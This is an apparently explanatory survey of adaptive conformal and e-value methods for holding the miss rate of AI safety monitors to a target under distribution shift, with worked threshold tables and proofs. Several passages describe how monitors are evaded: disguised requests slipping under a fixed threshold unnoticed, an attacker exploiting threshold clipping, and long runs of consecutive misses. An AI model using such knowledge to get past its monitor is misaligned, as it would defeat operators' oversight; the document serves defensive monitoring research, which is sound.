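# Adaptive conformal and e-value methods for controlling how often AI monitors miss, under distribution shift

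## Monitors, misses and two kinds of guarantee

An AI monitor is a model that scores how suspicious another AI system's activity is, based on the prompts the system receives, the text it writes or the actions it takes. When a score reaches a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the operator can block the output, send the case to a human reviewer or halt the system. Adaptive conformal methods and e-value methods are statistical procedures for adjusting or checking that threshold while the monitor is running. They are meant to keep the frequency of missed unsafe cases close to a rate the operator chooses, say 1%, even when the cases change in ways nobody foresaw.

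The conformal methods come from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s to attach a reliable error rate to the output of any predictive model. Its standard form works only if future cases resemble past ones. The adaptive versions go back to Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which dropped that condition by correcting the error setting after every observation. An e-value is a running measure of evidence, here that the miss rate is too high. An operator can check it as often as they like without invalidating the test.

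### The monitor and its threshold

An episode is one unit that the monitor evaluates as a whole, such as a prompt, an action or a conversation. The monitor gives each episode a suspicion score s between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when s is at or above the threshold τ. A miss is an unsafe episode with s below τ. Lowering τ can turn a miss into an alarm but never an alarm into a miss, so reducing misses this way always adds alarms, many of them false.

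Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, built a monitor of this type for conversations. In one of their tests they took recorded attempts to provoke a language model into harmful replies and passed each conversation, turn by turn, to Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text. Their alarm goes off at the first turn whose score crosses the threshold, which amounts to scoring the conversation by its most suspicious turn. (Their scores measure safety, so the alarm sounds when a score drops too low; turning the scale over gives the convention used here.)

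### Three ways to count misses

"The monitor misses 1%" can mean three things, depending on the denominator. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 episodes, of which 100 are unsafe.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 405 | 495 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The monitor missed five unsafe episodes. That is 0.5% of all checks, 5% of the unsafe episodes (the false-negative rate) and 1% of the 500 episodes it let through (the false-omission rate).

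The three rates differ more when unsafe episodes are rare. If the same monitor checks 10,000 episodes, of which only 100 are unsafe, the false-negative rate is still 5%, but misses per check fall to 0.05% and the false-omission rate to about 0.09%, although the monitor has not improved. With the monitor switched off, every unsafe episode gets through, so the false-negative rate is 100%, but the other two rates are both 1%. An operator who had asked for "at most 1% misses" per check could therefore meet that target with no monitor. The false-negative rate is the relevant number for judging how likely an attack is to succeed, and the calibration methods below control it.

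### Calibrating a fixed threshold

The simplest way to hold the false-negative rate near a target level α is to choose τ once, before deployment, using past cases that people have labelled. This works if the past cases and the next one are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution; informally, the order carries no information. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck also meet it, even though they are not independent, since each card dealt changes what remains.

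If n past scores and the next score are exchangeable, and there are no ties, the next score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Calibration relies on this fact. With 99 past scores, the next score has exactly a 5% chance of being among the five lowest of the 100, whatever the scores mean and however the monitor computes them.

Split conformal calibration turns this into a procedure. The operator sets aside labelled cases that were not used to train the monitor, scores them, and reads the threshold off the sorted scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, show how to calibrate within a single class, so that a medical classifier, for example, has a known error rate among patients who have cancer. For a monitor, the relevant class is the unsafe cases, so only those are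 used to set the threshold.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave the more general rule that most work on monitors now uses. Let n be the number of unsafe calibration cases, and let the empirical risk at τ be the share of them that score below τ. The operator picks the highest τ for which

(n/(n+1)) · (empirical risk) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

With n = 99 and α = 5%, if m calibration cases score below τ, the empirical risk is m/99 and the left-hand side is (m + 1)/100. The rule therefore allows at most four calibration misses. If the lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.43, the threshold is the fifth, τ = 0.40, because the case at 0.40 still triggers an alarm and only the four below it are misses. The observed miss rate is 4/99, or about 4.0%, which is a little under the target because the term 1/(n+1) counts the next case as a miss.

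The proof compares the real operator with an imaginary one who can also see the next unsafe case. The imaginary operator picks the highest threshold that misses at most five of all 100 cases. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one that comes next, so this threshold misses the next case with probability at most 5/100. The real operator sees only 99 cases and assumes the last one will be missed. The real operator's threshold is therefore never higher than the imaginary operator's, so its probability of missing the next case is also at most 5/100.

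Low targets need many unsafe calibration cases. At α = 1%, the rule cannot hold with fewer than 99 of them, even if the monitor misses none, because 1/(n+1) alone exceeds the target. The threshold then drops to 0 and the monitor raises an alarm on everything. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language-model agents in predictive maintenance, shows the same problem with the opposite error. The goal was to limit needless abstention to 1%, but 50 calibration engines were too few, so the monitor never abstained. Where one episode in a hundred is unsafe, finding 99 unsafe cases means labelling about 9,900 episodes. A red team can write unsafe cases instead, but these come from a different source than the cases the monitor will meet, so exchangeability is doubtful from the start.

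The rule also covers losses other than a plain hit or miss, provided the loss is bounded and never grows as the threshold becomes more cautious. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled the share of pixels that a model missed in images of gut polyps. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the loss can grow as the threshold becomes more cautious, the risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. The false-omission rate can grow in this way. If a lower τ flags 100 more safe episodes in the table above but no more unsafe ones, five misses remain among 400 episodes let through, and the rate rises from 1% to 1.25%.

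### What the 5% is an average of

Conformal risk control guarantees a miss rate on average over both the draw of the calibration cases and the draw of the next unsafe case. But an operator has only one calibration set, which may produce a monitor with a miss rate above or below that average. For independent cases with continuous scores, Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the error rate across calibration sets, a result due to Vovk. With 99 unsafe cases and α = 5%, the monitor's true miss rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets lead to a true miss rate above 5%, and roughly one in ten leads to a rate above 8%.

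An operator who finds this guarantee too loose can ask for one that holds with high probability over the calibration draw. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) presents both versions. In the stricter one, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold and accepts only thresholds whose bound is at or below α. In the running example, to keep the miss rate within 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets, the monitor can have only one calibration miss instead of four. The threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.15, which raises the number of false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this version where a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that exchangeability is not enough for this version, and the cases must be independent draws from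 one distribution.

Neither version limits the miss rate for a particular kind of unsafe episode. If 95% of unsafe requests are in plain English and the monitor catches all of them, while 5% are in a cipher and it catches none, its false-negative rate is 5%, which meets the target. When the operator can recognise the groups beforehand, setting a separate threshold for each one solves the problem, provided every group has enough calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs are so varied that no exact input ever recurs, any method that offers a guarantee for each individual input under all distributions gives uninformative answers. A monitor with α = 5% would have to raise an alarm on each input, harmless or not, with probability at least 95%.

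Calibration also cannot improve a poor score. If s were random noise, the rule would still achieve a false-negative rate of 5%, but only by flagging about 95% of all episodes, safe or unsafe.

### A shift that leaves no trace

All of this assumes that the next unsafe case is like the ones in the calibration set. Suppose the monitor with τ = 0.40 misses 5% of unsafe episodes once deployed. It checks 10,000 episodes a week, 200 of them unsafe, and raises false alarms on 5% of the safe ones. In a typical week it catches 190 unsafe episodes, misses 10, and raises 490 false alarms, for a total of 680 alarms.

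Then a new way of disguising requests spreads and soon accounts for 30% of unsafe episodes. Half of the disguised requests score below 0.40. The false-negative rate is now 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%, and the monitor misses 37 unsafe episodes each week instead of 10. The operator sees 653 alarms, down from 680, but the weekly count varies by about 25 in either direction by chance, so the drop looks unremarkable. The calibration report still shows four misses in 99. The extra misses would be discovered only if someone reviewed the episodes that raised no alarm.

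Some theorems bound how much the guarantee can weaken under shift. They use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Angelopoulos and Bates state a bound equal to α plus twice the weighted average distance between the calibration cases and the new one. In the example, that distance can be as large as 0.3, which gives a bound on the miss rate of about 64%, too loose to be of much use. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a study of screening for hazardous DNA-synthesis orders, measured similar distances, from 0.19 to 0.44, when it held out whole taxonomic families, and the shift term dominated the bound. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested language models' tool calls and found that violations under frozen thresholds grew with the size of the shift.

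Reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee if the operator knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become and if nothing else has changed. But the operator doesn't know at first that a new disguise exists, and doesn't know how common it is even after discovering it.

### One episode and the long run

The calibrated threshold has a per-episode guarantee, which bounds the probability of error in a single episode. If an unsafe episode arrives tomorrow, the chance of missing it is at most 5%. This is the probability before anyone has seen what is in the episode, and the bound holds only under an assumption about where the episode comes from.

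Without any such assumption, the guarantee can only be met trivially. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) explains that if the data can be anything, a predictor that must be right with high probability at the next step has to output essentially every possible answer. A monitor with this guarantee would have to raise an alarm on practically everything.

A long-run guarantee bounds the average error over many episodes for every possible sequence of data. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, define it by scoring each round 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and requiring the average score over the first T rounds to differ from the target rate α by no more than a margin that shrinks as T grows. The definition does not involve probability. With α set to 5%, the monitor will miss about 500 of the next 10,000 unsafe episodes, whatever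 methods attackers use and however often they change them. Meeting this guarantee requires adjusting the threshold, and to adjust it in the right direction, the operator has to learn which episodes were unsafe after the monitor has made its decisions.

Gui and colleagues call the long-run guarantee the weaker of the two. This weakness matters for safety because the guarantee doesn't restrict when the misses occur. A monitor that misses fifty of a thousand unsafe episodes meets a 5% target whether the misses are spread evenly or it catches the first 950 episodes and misses the last fifty.

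## 2021: a threshold that corrects itself after each error

The simplest way to keep a threshold up to date is online conformal prediction, which adds each case to the calibration set as soon as its label arrives and computes the next threshold from the enlarged set. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, explain that if all cases are independent draws from one distribution, the percentage of errors will very probably be close to the chosen level α. The result rests on a theorem that Vovk published in 2002 and that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook. When the data are exchangeable and no scores tie, errors at different steps are independent, even though every prediction reuses the same past cases. This is because the newest case's rank among the first t cases does not depend on the order in which the earlier ones arrived, and for a given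 set of cases the earlier errors depend only on that order. The errors therefore behave like tosses of a biased coin, and their frequency settles at α over many cases.

A calibration set that keeps all its old cases adapts slowly to a shift. Suppose the operator has 2,000 unsafe cases on file when the disguise from the previous section appears, and then adds 200 a week, 60 of them disguised. After five weeks, disguised requests make up 30% of the unsafe traffic but only 10% of the calibration set, so the threshold is still too high.

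Reweighting the calibration cases can correct for a known shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils. They deliberately changed the mix of test conditions and aimed for intervals that contain the true noise level 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 82.2% of the time on average, and reweighted intervals 90.8%. But the researchers knew the right weights because they had produced the shift themselves. Reweighting also requires a calibration set with some cases of every kind that can occur, so it can't correct for a new disguise.

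Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, studied a forecaster who announces probabilities for a sequence of events, such as daily rain, without assuming anything about the sequence. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can always achieve this in the long run by randomising, and that any forecaster who doesn't randomise will fail on some sequence. Mathematicians are still working out how fast the forecasts can improve. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, proved that the total error over T forecasts need not grow faster than about T to the power 0.663, the first explicit exponent below the classical 2/3.

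Calibrated probabilities do not limit misses, however. If 2% of episodes are unsafe, a monitor that assigns every episode a 2% probability of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to stop. In 2021 there was still no simple method that could use any existing model's scores to hold the frequency of errors to a target on every possible sequence, without knowledge of the shift.

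### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès supplied one and called it adaptive conformal inference (ACI). They wrote it for prediction sets, such as an interval that should contain tomorrow's market volatility. With the error level set to 10%, a conformal interval is just wide enough to have contained 90% of the outcomes in the calibration set. After a shift, the same setting may produce errors 20% of the time. But there may be another setting, say 4%, at which the intervals now fail 10% of the time. ACI treats this setting as an unknown that keeps changing, and estimates it from the errors as they occur:

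α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here α is the fixed target, α(t) is the working level at step t, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. An error lowers the working level by γ(1−α), which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by γα, which narrows the next one. Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err(t) with a weighted average of recent errors. The results were almost identical, but the working level moved more smoothly.

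For a monitor it is easier to move the threshold directly. Each time the operator learns that an episode was unsafe, the rule is

τ(t+1) = τ(t) + γ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the monitor missed the episode and 0 if it raised an alarm. A miss lowers τ by γ(1−α), and a catch raises it by γα. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analyse a rule of this form for prediction sets. Safe episodes leave τ where it is, so the frequency under control is the false-negative rate. (The 2021 paper counted errors at every step; the extension to false-negative rates followed in 2022.)

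The two moves are sized to cancel on average when the miss rate equals the target α. With α = 5%, one miss lowers the threshold as much as 19 catches raise it. If the current probability of missing an unsafe case is p, the average move is γ(α − p), which is negative when the monitor misses too often and positive when it misses too rarely. Gibbs and Candès point out that their rule is also a form of gradient descent, a standard method in online learning. They do not build on this connection because the usual analysis compares a method with the best fixed setting, and under distribution shift the best setting changes.

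### Ten unsafe cases

Suppose disguised requests begin to reach the monitor from the previous section, which has τ = 0.40 and α = 5%. Setting γ to 0.1, which is large, makes the changes in τ easy to see. A miss then lowers τ by 0.095, and a catch raises it by 0.005.

| Unsafe case | Threshold τ | Score s | Result | Next τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.72 | catch | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.55 | catch | 0.410 |
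| 3 | 0.410 | 0.38 | miss | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.315 | 0.81 | catch | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.320 | 0.29 | miss | 0.225 |
| 6 | 0.225 | 0.64 | catch | 0.230 |
| 7 | 0.230 | 0.34 | catch | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.90 | catch | 0.240 |
| 9 | 0.240 | 0.21 | miss | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.31 | catch | 0.150 |

A threshold fixed at 0.40 would have missed five of these cases (3, 5, 7, 9 and 10). The moving threshold missed three, because earlier misses had lowered it below the scores of cases 7 and 10. Three misses in ten is still six times the target rate. The rule can lower the threshold only after a miss, so it cannot prevent the first failures of a new kind. The table does not show false alarms, but a monitor with τ = 0.15 will flag many more safe episodes than one with τ = 0.40.

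The final threshold depends only on the number of misses, not on which cases were missed. A 5% target allows 0.5 misses in ten cases. The monitor missed three, which is 2.5 too many, so with a step size of 0.1 the threshold ended 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 below its starting point.

### Why the miss rate must approach the target

The result follows from this bookkeeping in a few lines. Gibbs and Candès proved it for their working level, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved it for the direct threshold. The proof below is for a monitor whose scores and starting threshold τ(1) are between 0 and 1.

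The threshold can never leave the range from 0 to 1 by more than one step. If τ is at or below 0, every score reaches it, so the monitor raises an alarm on everything and cannot miss. The next move must therefore be upward. This means that τ can fall only from a value above 0, and it falls by γ(1−α), so it always stays above −γ(1−α). If τ is above 1, no score reaches it, so the next unsafe case is certain to be a miss and the next move is downward. Hence τ can rise only from a value of at most 1, and it never exceeds 1 + γα. All possible thresholds lie in an interval of length

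(1 + γα) + γ(1−α) = 1 + γ.

Now add up the moves over N unsafe cases, of which the monitor misses M. Each case contributes γα, and each miss also subtracts γ. The intermediate thresholds cancel (mathematicians call such a sum telescoping), which leaves

τ(N+1) − τ(1) = γ(αN − M).

Dividing by γN gives the distance between the observed miss rate M/N and the target. Since both thresholds lie in an interval of length 1 + γ, they differ by at most that much, and so

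|M/N − α| ≤ (1 + γ)/(γN).

No step of the proof involves probability. The bound holds for every sequence of scores, and for every N.

With γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11/N. At 200 unsafe episodes a week, the miss rate is certain to be within 5.5 percentage points of the target after one week, so with a 5% target it could be as high as 10.5%. After five weeks, the margin is 1.1 points. After 10,000 unsafe episodes, which takes nearly a year, the monitor will have missed between 489 and 511 of them. A smaller step weakens the bound. With γ = 0.005, the margin is 201/N, or about 2 points after 10,000 unsafe episodes.

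The argument works from any later threshold as well as from the first, so the operator can start counting misses at any moment. This rules out stretches such as fifty misses in a row, which a long-run guarantee alone would permit. With γ = 0.1 and α = 5%, eleven misses in a row bring τ to 0 or below from anywhere in its range, so the next unsafe episode must trigger an alarm.

Adapting to a shift can require extra misses. Rearranging the same equation gives the number of misses beyond the permitted αN as (τ(1) − τ(N+1))/γ. If a shift makes the right threshold 0.3 lower than the current one, the monitor must miss three more unsafe cases than αN permits to reach it with γ = 0.1, and sixty more with γ = 0.005. Gibbs and Candès use a similar calculation to argue that their bound is close to the best possible for the period just after the start, unless the initial setting is assumed to be good.

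For long sequences, however, the bound is tighter than the random variation of independent errors. Gui and colleagues compare the rule with an ideal predictor that has exactly the right error probability at every step. If that predictor's errors are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(α(1−α)N), which is about 22 for 10,000 cases at 5%. The rule with γ = 0.1 is guaranteed to stay within 11 errors of the target. It does this by moving the threshold after every case, even when nothing has changed, which makes the miss probability oscillate.

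### What the proof does not assume

The bound holds for every sequence of scores, so the cases need not be independent or come from a fixed source. Shifts can be sudden and as frequent as an attacker likes, and the attacker may know the current threshold and choose the next prompt accordingly. Foster and Vohra's forecaster had to randomise to withstand such an opponent. ACI does not, because its task is easier. It has to get only one frequency right, rather than one for every forecast value, and it can always fall back on a setting that rules out errors, whereas no probability forecast does so.

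The bound also holds when the monitor is poor. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, observed that the proof by Gibbs and Candès uses nothing from conformal prediction. It works for any method whose prediction sets include every possible outcome when the working level is 0 or less and no outcomes when it is 1 or more. Between these levels, even completely random prediction sets satisfy the bound. On the non-exchangeable data sets they tested in an online setting, simpler predictors without conformal calibration produced sets about as informative as the conformal ones, with less computation.

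As with a fixed calibrated threshold, meeting the target miss rate is no evidence that the monitor works. The operator would notice a useless score from the high number of false alarms.

### What it does assume

The proof requires one threshold at which the monitor always raises an alarm and another at which it never does, and τ must be free to go slightly past both. *When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety analysis with learned models of an environment, restates the theorem with the condition that the operator must not clip the working level. Clipping can raise the miss rate even though a threshold of −0.09 produces the same alarms as a threshold of 0. Suppose the operator resets every negative τ to 0, again with γ = 0.1 and α = 5%. After one catch, τ is 0.005. An attacker whose prompts score 0.001 gets the next one through, the threshold returns to 0, and the cycle repeats, so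 the monitor misses every second unsafe case. Without clipping, the miss lowers τ from 0.005 to −0.090, and 19 catches must follow before another miss is possible, so the monitor misses one unsafe case in twenty.

ACI steers the miss rate towards 5% even when the monitor could do better, so a very good monitor ends up missing cases it could have caught. If a monitor gave every unsafe case a score of 0.9, a fixed threshold of 0.40 would catch them all. Under the update rule, each catch raises τ by 0.005, so after 101 catches τ has risen from 0.40 to 0.905 and the monitor misses the next case. In exchange, the higher threshold reduces false alarms. An operator who wants only an upper limit on the miss rate can cap τ. The cap can only put the threshold below the value implied by the running count of misses, so the upper half of the bound still holds and only the lower half is lost.

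The remaining assumption is the hardest to meet. The rule needs the true label after every decision, including decisions to let an episode through. Gibbs and Candès say their method is for settings where the outcome becomes known at every step, and they list delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem. Market volatility can be measured the next day regardless of the prediction. But a monitor's operator usually examines the episodes that raised an alarm. If only those episodes are labeled, every unsafe episode on record is one the monitor caught, so the threshold rises after each one and the monitor misses more and more.

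### Stock volatility and election night

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on two real datasets with γ = 0.005 and a target of 90% coverage (α = 0.1), meaning that 90% of outcomes should fall inside their intervals.

The first test compared two ways of setting prediction intervals for the daily volatility of share prices, measured as the square of the day's return. One used ACI, and the other kept the working level at 10% throughout. Each day, both versions refitted a standard volatility model, GARCH(1,1), to the previous 1,250 trading days (about five years) and predicted the next day's volatility. The score was the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility, and both versions set the width of each interval from the scores of the same 1,250 days. They differed only in whether the level responded to errors.

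For each version they computed local coverage, the average over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years. They examined twelve stocks and indices and showed four in the main text, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them. On those four, the fixed version's local coverage strayed far from 90%, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae it collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI did well on all twelve. On the four in the main text, its local coverage stayed within the range expected if errors were independent and each had probability 10%. Over 500 days, such errors typically move coverage a little over one percentage point from 90%.

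Because of how the four stocks were chosen, the charts show what ACI can correct but not how often a fixed level fails. Still, a careful analyst might well use a rolling five-year calibration window, and that window was not enough when the market changed quickly.

The second test replayed the 2020 US presidential election, when *The Washington Post* had used a conformal method to predict county vote totals on election night. Gibbs and Candès predicted Joe Biden's votes in 3,111 counties from the previous election's result and from data on ethnicity, age, sex, income and education. To imitate results coming in from east to west, they sorted the counties by time zone and shuffled them within each zone. Predictions began after the first 500 counties. At every step they randomly split the counties already counted, using three quarters to fit the model and one quarter to calibrate it.

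Local coverage, measured over 300 counties this time, dropped sharply with a fixed level whenever the count crossed into a new time zone. With ACI it stayed near 90% all night, and the deviations were again about as large as those of independent errors. The order of the counties was simplified, because it ignored that large urban counties also tend to report later than small rural ones.

In both tests ACI performed much better than the theorem guarantees. For a window of 500 steps with γ = 0.005, the bound allows an error rate between 0 and about 50%. For the roughly 2,600 predictions of the election replay, it guarantees an overall error rate within 7 percentage points of the target. The good results therefore depended partly on the data, which changed in ways that a slowly moving level could follow, and on the choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès repeated the volatility test without dividing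 the prediction error by the predicted volatility, ACI's local coverage swung much further from 90%. A larger step size could only partly correct this. The long-run guarantee is the same for both scores, but errors clustered more with the undivided one.

Gibbs and Candès call two domains a limited test. Also, no attacker was choosing share prices or vote totals to make the intervals fail, and every outcome was available before the next prediction.

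### A result for environments that change slowly

To explain why ACI does better than its worst case, Gibbs and Candès analysed it under assumptions they considered simplified but representative. They used a hidden Markov model, in which the environment is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own data distribution, and the next state depends only on the current one. They also assumed that the predictor stays fixed and that ACI has run long enough for the effect of its starting point to wear off.

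Their first theorem in this setting bounds the probability that the error frequency over T steps is far from α. One part of the bound is what independent errors would give, and the other depends on how long the environment stays in states where the current setting produces too many or too few errors. This second part is small when the environment shifts little from one step to the next and the step size suits it.

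A further theorem concerns the error probability at a single step, about which the long-run guarantee says nothing. Let D be the average distance that the ideal working level moves from one step to the next, and let L measure how strongly the error probability reacts to the working level (in the ideal case L = 1). Then

average of (error probability − α)² ≤ L(1+γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

A larger step reduces the first term, which comes from the shift, because ACI catches up sooner, but it increases the second, which comes from the constant movement of the working level. The best compromise is γ = √(2D), so a faster-changing environment calls for a larger step. Because nobody knows D in practice, Gibbs and Candès offered this as support for a rule of thumb, and researchers spent several more years working on how to choose the step size.

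The theorem gives a weak numerical guarantee. With L = 1, γ = 0.005 and no shift, it allows a typical gap of 5 percentage points between the error probability and the target. If the ideal level moves by only 0.0001 per step on average, the best step size is about 0.014, and the typical gap can be as large as 12 points, which is more than the 10% target error rate in the paper's experiments.

In their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès listed three of the earlier theorem's assumptions: the size of the shift is known, the data follow a hidden Markov model, and nobody refits the predictor. They wrote that none of these could reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and they replaced the theorem with one that needs none of them. Their volatility and election tests had already broken the third assumption by refitting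 the model at every step.

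## 2022: from coverage errors to false-negative rates

The 2021 rule counts every step as either an error or a success, but many failures come in degrees. A model that estimates distances in a camera image may be right about most of the image but wrong about one pedestrian. A monitor may stop an agent after its third harmful action instead of its first. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended adaptive conformal inference to such failures. The researchers named the false-negative rate as one of the quantities their method, Rolling Risk Control (Rolling RC), could control.

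### Any bounded loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome of one step was. Feldman and colleagues put it in the place of the error indicator:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γ(loss(t) − r).

Here r is the average loss the operator will accept, and θ is a parameter that makes the predictions more cautious as it grows. A monitor becomes more cautious as its threshold τ falls, so for a monitor θ = −τ. If a miss has a loss of 1, a catch has a loss of 0 and r = α, this is the threshold update from the previous section. With graded losses, the correction depends on the size of the failure. With r = 0.2, a loss of 0.9 moves θ seven times as far as a loss of 0.3.

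The theorem requires a bounded loss and two extremes. Above some value M of the parameter, the method must give the fully cautious answer, which includes every possible outcome, and this answer must always have a loss below r. Below some value m, it must give the empty answer, which must always have a loss above r. The operator must also keep γ, m and M fixed. Then, for every sequence of data and every predictive model, the average loss over T steps differs from r by at most

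(M − m + 4γB)/(γT),

where B is the largest size the loss can have. (The main text of the paper omits the division by γ, but the proof in its appendix includes it.) The proof is the telescoping sum again. For a monitor with scores between 0 and 1, the bound is (1 + 4γ)/(γT). This is slightly looser than the earlier (1 + γ)/(γN) because Feldman and colleagues also allow negative losses.

The theorem places no restriction on the loss between the two extremes. Conformal risk control, which sets a fixed threshold, can fail when more caution sometimes increases the loss, but Rolling RC still keeps the long-run average loss at r.

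The operator can use any function to convert θ into a threshold, as long as the two extremes exist. For example, if a monitor's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, equal steps in log-odds adjust the threshold finely at both ends. But log-odds never produce a threshold of exactly 0, so the operator has to add a rule that the monitor raises an alarm on everything once θ passes, say, 10. If m is −10, the range M − m is 20 instead of 1, and the bound is about 20 times weaker for the same γ. Feldman and colleagues tried several such functions on time series. The best one, which made larger corrections when the latest outcome was far from the edge of its interval, gave narrower intervals and shorter runs of errors than moving the interval edges by fixed steps.

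### Distances in street scenes

Feldman and colleagues' main demonstration used KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, with measured distances for points in each image. A neural network predicted an interval of distances for every pixel. The loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the interval, and the target was 20%. They trained the network on the first 6,000 frames, then continued training and recalibrating it frame by frame, and measured the results on frames 8,001 to 10,000. On average, the intervals contained the true distance for 80.00% of the pixels and were 18.04 metres wide.

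The match to two decimals is not very surprising, because θ settled down on this data. Over any T steps, the gap between the average loss and the target equals the net movement of θ divided by γT. The step size γ was 0.2, so γT is 400 over 2,000 frames, and even if θ had ended 2 units from where it began, the average would have been within half a percentage point of the target. The theorem alone could not have ensured such a close match. Feldman and colleagues report setting m and M to −9,999 and 9,999 in their experiments, and with that range the bound permits a gap of about 50 after 2,000 frames, even though the loss cannot exceed 1.

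The average also did not show poor coverage at the center of some frames, where a driver would look for obstacles. In more than 17% of frames, the intervals contained the true value for no more than 60% of the pixels in the central 50-by-50 square. Feldman and colleagues added a second loss, equal to 1 for each such frame and 0 otherwise, with a target of 10%. They kept a separate parameter for each loss and used the larger one to set the interval widths. Over ten trials, these central failures fell to 9.9% of frames, and overall coverage rose to about 85.6%, above the required 80%.

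With several losses, the method guarantees only an upper limit on each average loss. The most demanding loss determines how cautious the method is, and the others fall below their targets. Feldman and colleagues prove that all the averages reach their targets exactly only under a further condition that rules out having one parameter at its cautious extreme while another is at its lax extreme.

An operator can use the same construction to limit how often a monitor misses particular kinds of unsafe episode. Suppose the operator wants to miss at most 5% of all unsafe requests and at most 1% of those that seek help with cyberattacks. The operator keeps one threshold for each target, updates each on the cases that target covers, and runs the monitor at the lower of the two. Whenever either threshold is at or below 0, the monitor raises an alarm on everything, so both upper limits hold. The operator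 can learn a request's category along with its label, whereas separate thresholds for separate groups would require knowing the category when the request arrives. However, every episode, including harmless ones, faces the stricter threshold.

This construction cannot limit misses and false alarms at the same time, because no single threshold is the most cautious choice for both. Raising an alarm on every episode prevents all misses but makes every safe episode a false alarm.

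### Penalising runs of errors

A long-run average doesn't depend on the order of the errors. Feldman and colleagues found a loss that does, the miscoverage counter, which goes up by 1 with every error and returns to 0 with every success. Three isolated errors add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the total loss, while three in a row add 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

The target for the counter is the average it would have under an ideal predictor, whose errors are independent and have probability α. That average is α/(1 − α), which is 1/9 for α = 10%. Since the counter is at least 1 at every error, holding its average at 1/9 also limits the error rate to 1/9, or about 11.1%.

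Feldman and colleagues tested this on five series: electricity consumption, the energy use of household appliances, road traffic, wind power and electricity prices. The model learned continuously, and they measured the results on time steps 8,001 to 20,000, with 20 random initialisations. When they controlled only the error rate, it matched the intended 10%, but the average counter was above 1/9, so errors were clustering. When they controlled the counter instead, both the counter and the error rate met their targets. The theorem does not strictly cover the counter, because it has no upper limit. They suggest capping it, but left it uncapped in their tests because it stayed small.

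For a monitor, the counter needs no cap, because a run of misses always ends once τ reaches 0. With α = 5% and a small step size, γ = 0.005, each miss lowers τ by 0.00475 under the ordinary rule, so an attacker who starts when τ is at its highest can get 211 unsafe episodes through in a row. With the counter as the loss, the first miss lowers τ by about 0.005, the second by 0.010 and the tenth by 0.050, so the longest possible run is 20.

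The drawback is a long period of extra caution. A run of 20 misses adds 210 to the total loss, which the rule offsets only over about 4,000 unsafe cases. The ordinary rule offsets 20 misses over 400 unsafe cases.

### Misses per check or misses per unsafe case

In Feldman and colleagues' setting, an input can have several correct labels, such as all the objects in a photograph, and the loss is the share of those labels that the prediction leaves out. A monitor's false negatives are different because it gives one verdict per episode. The share missed is either 0 or 1 for an unsafe episode, and undefined (0 divided by 0) for a safe one, because there is nothing to miss.

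If safe episodes have a loss of 0 and the method updates after every check, the average loss is misses per check and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem requires the empty answer, which for a monitor means no alarm, to have a loss above r at every step, but on a safe episode no alarm has a loss of 0.

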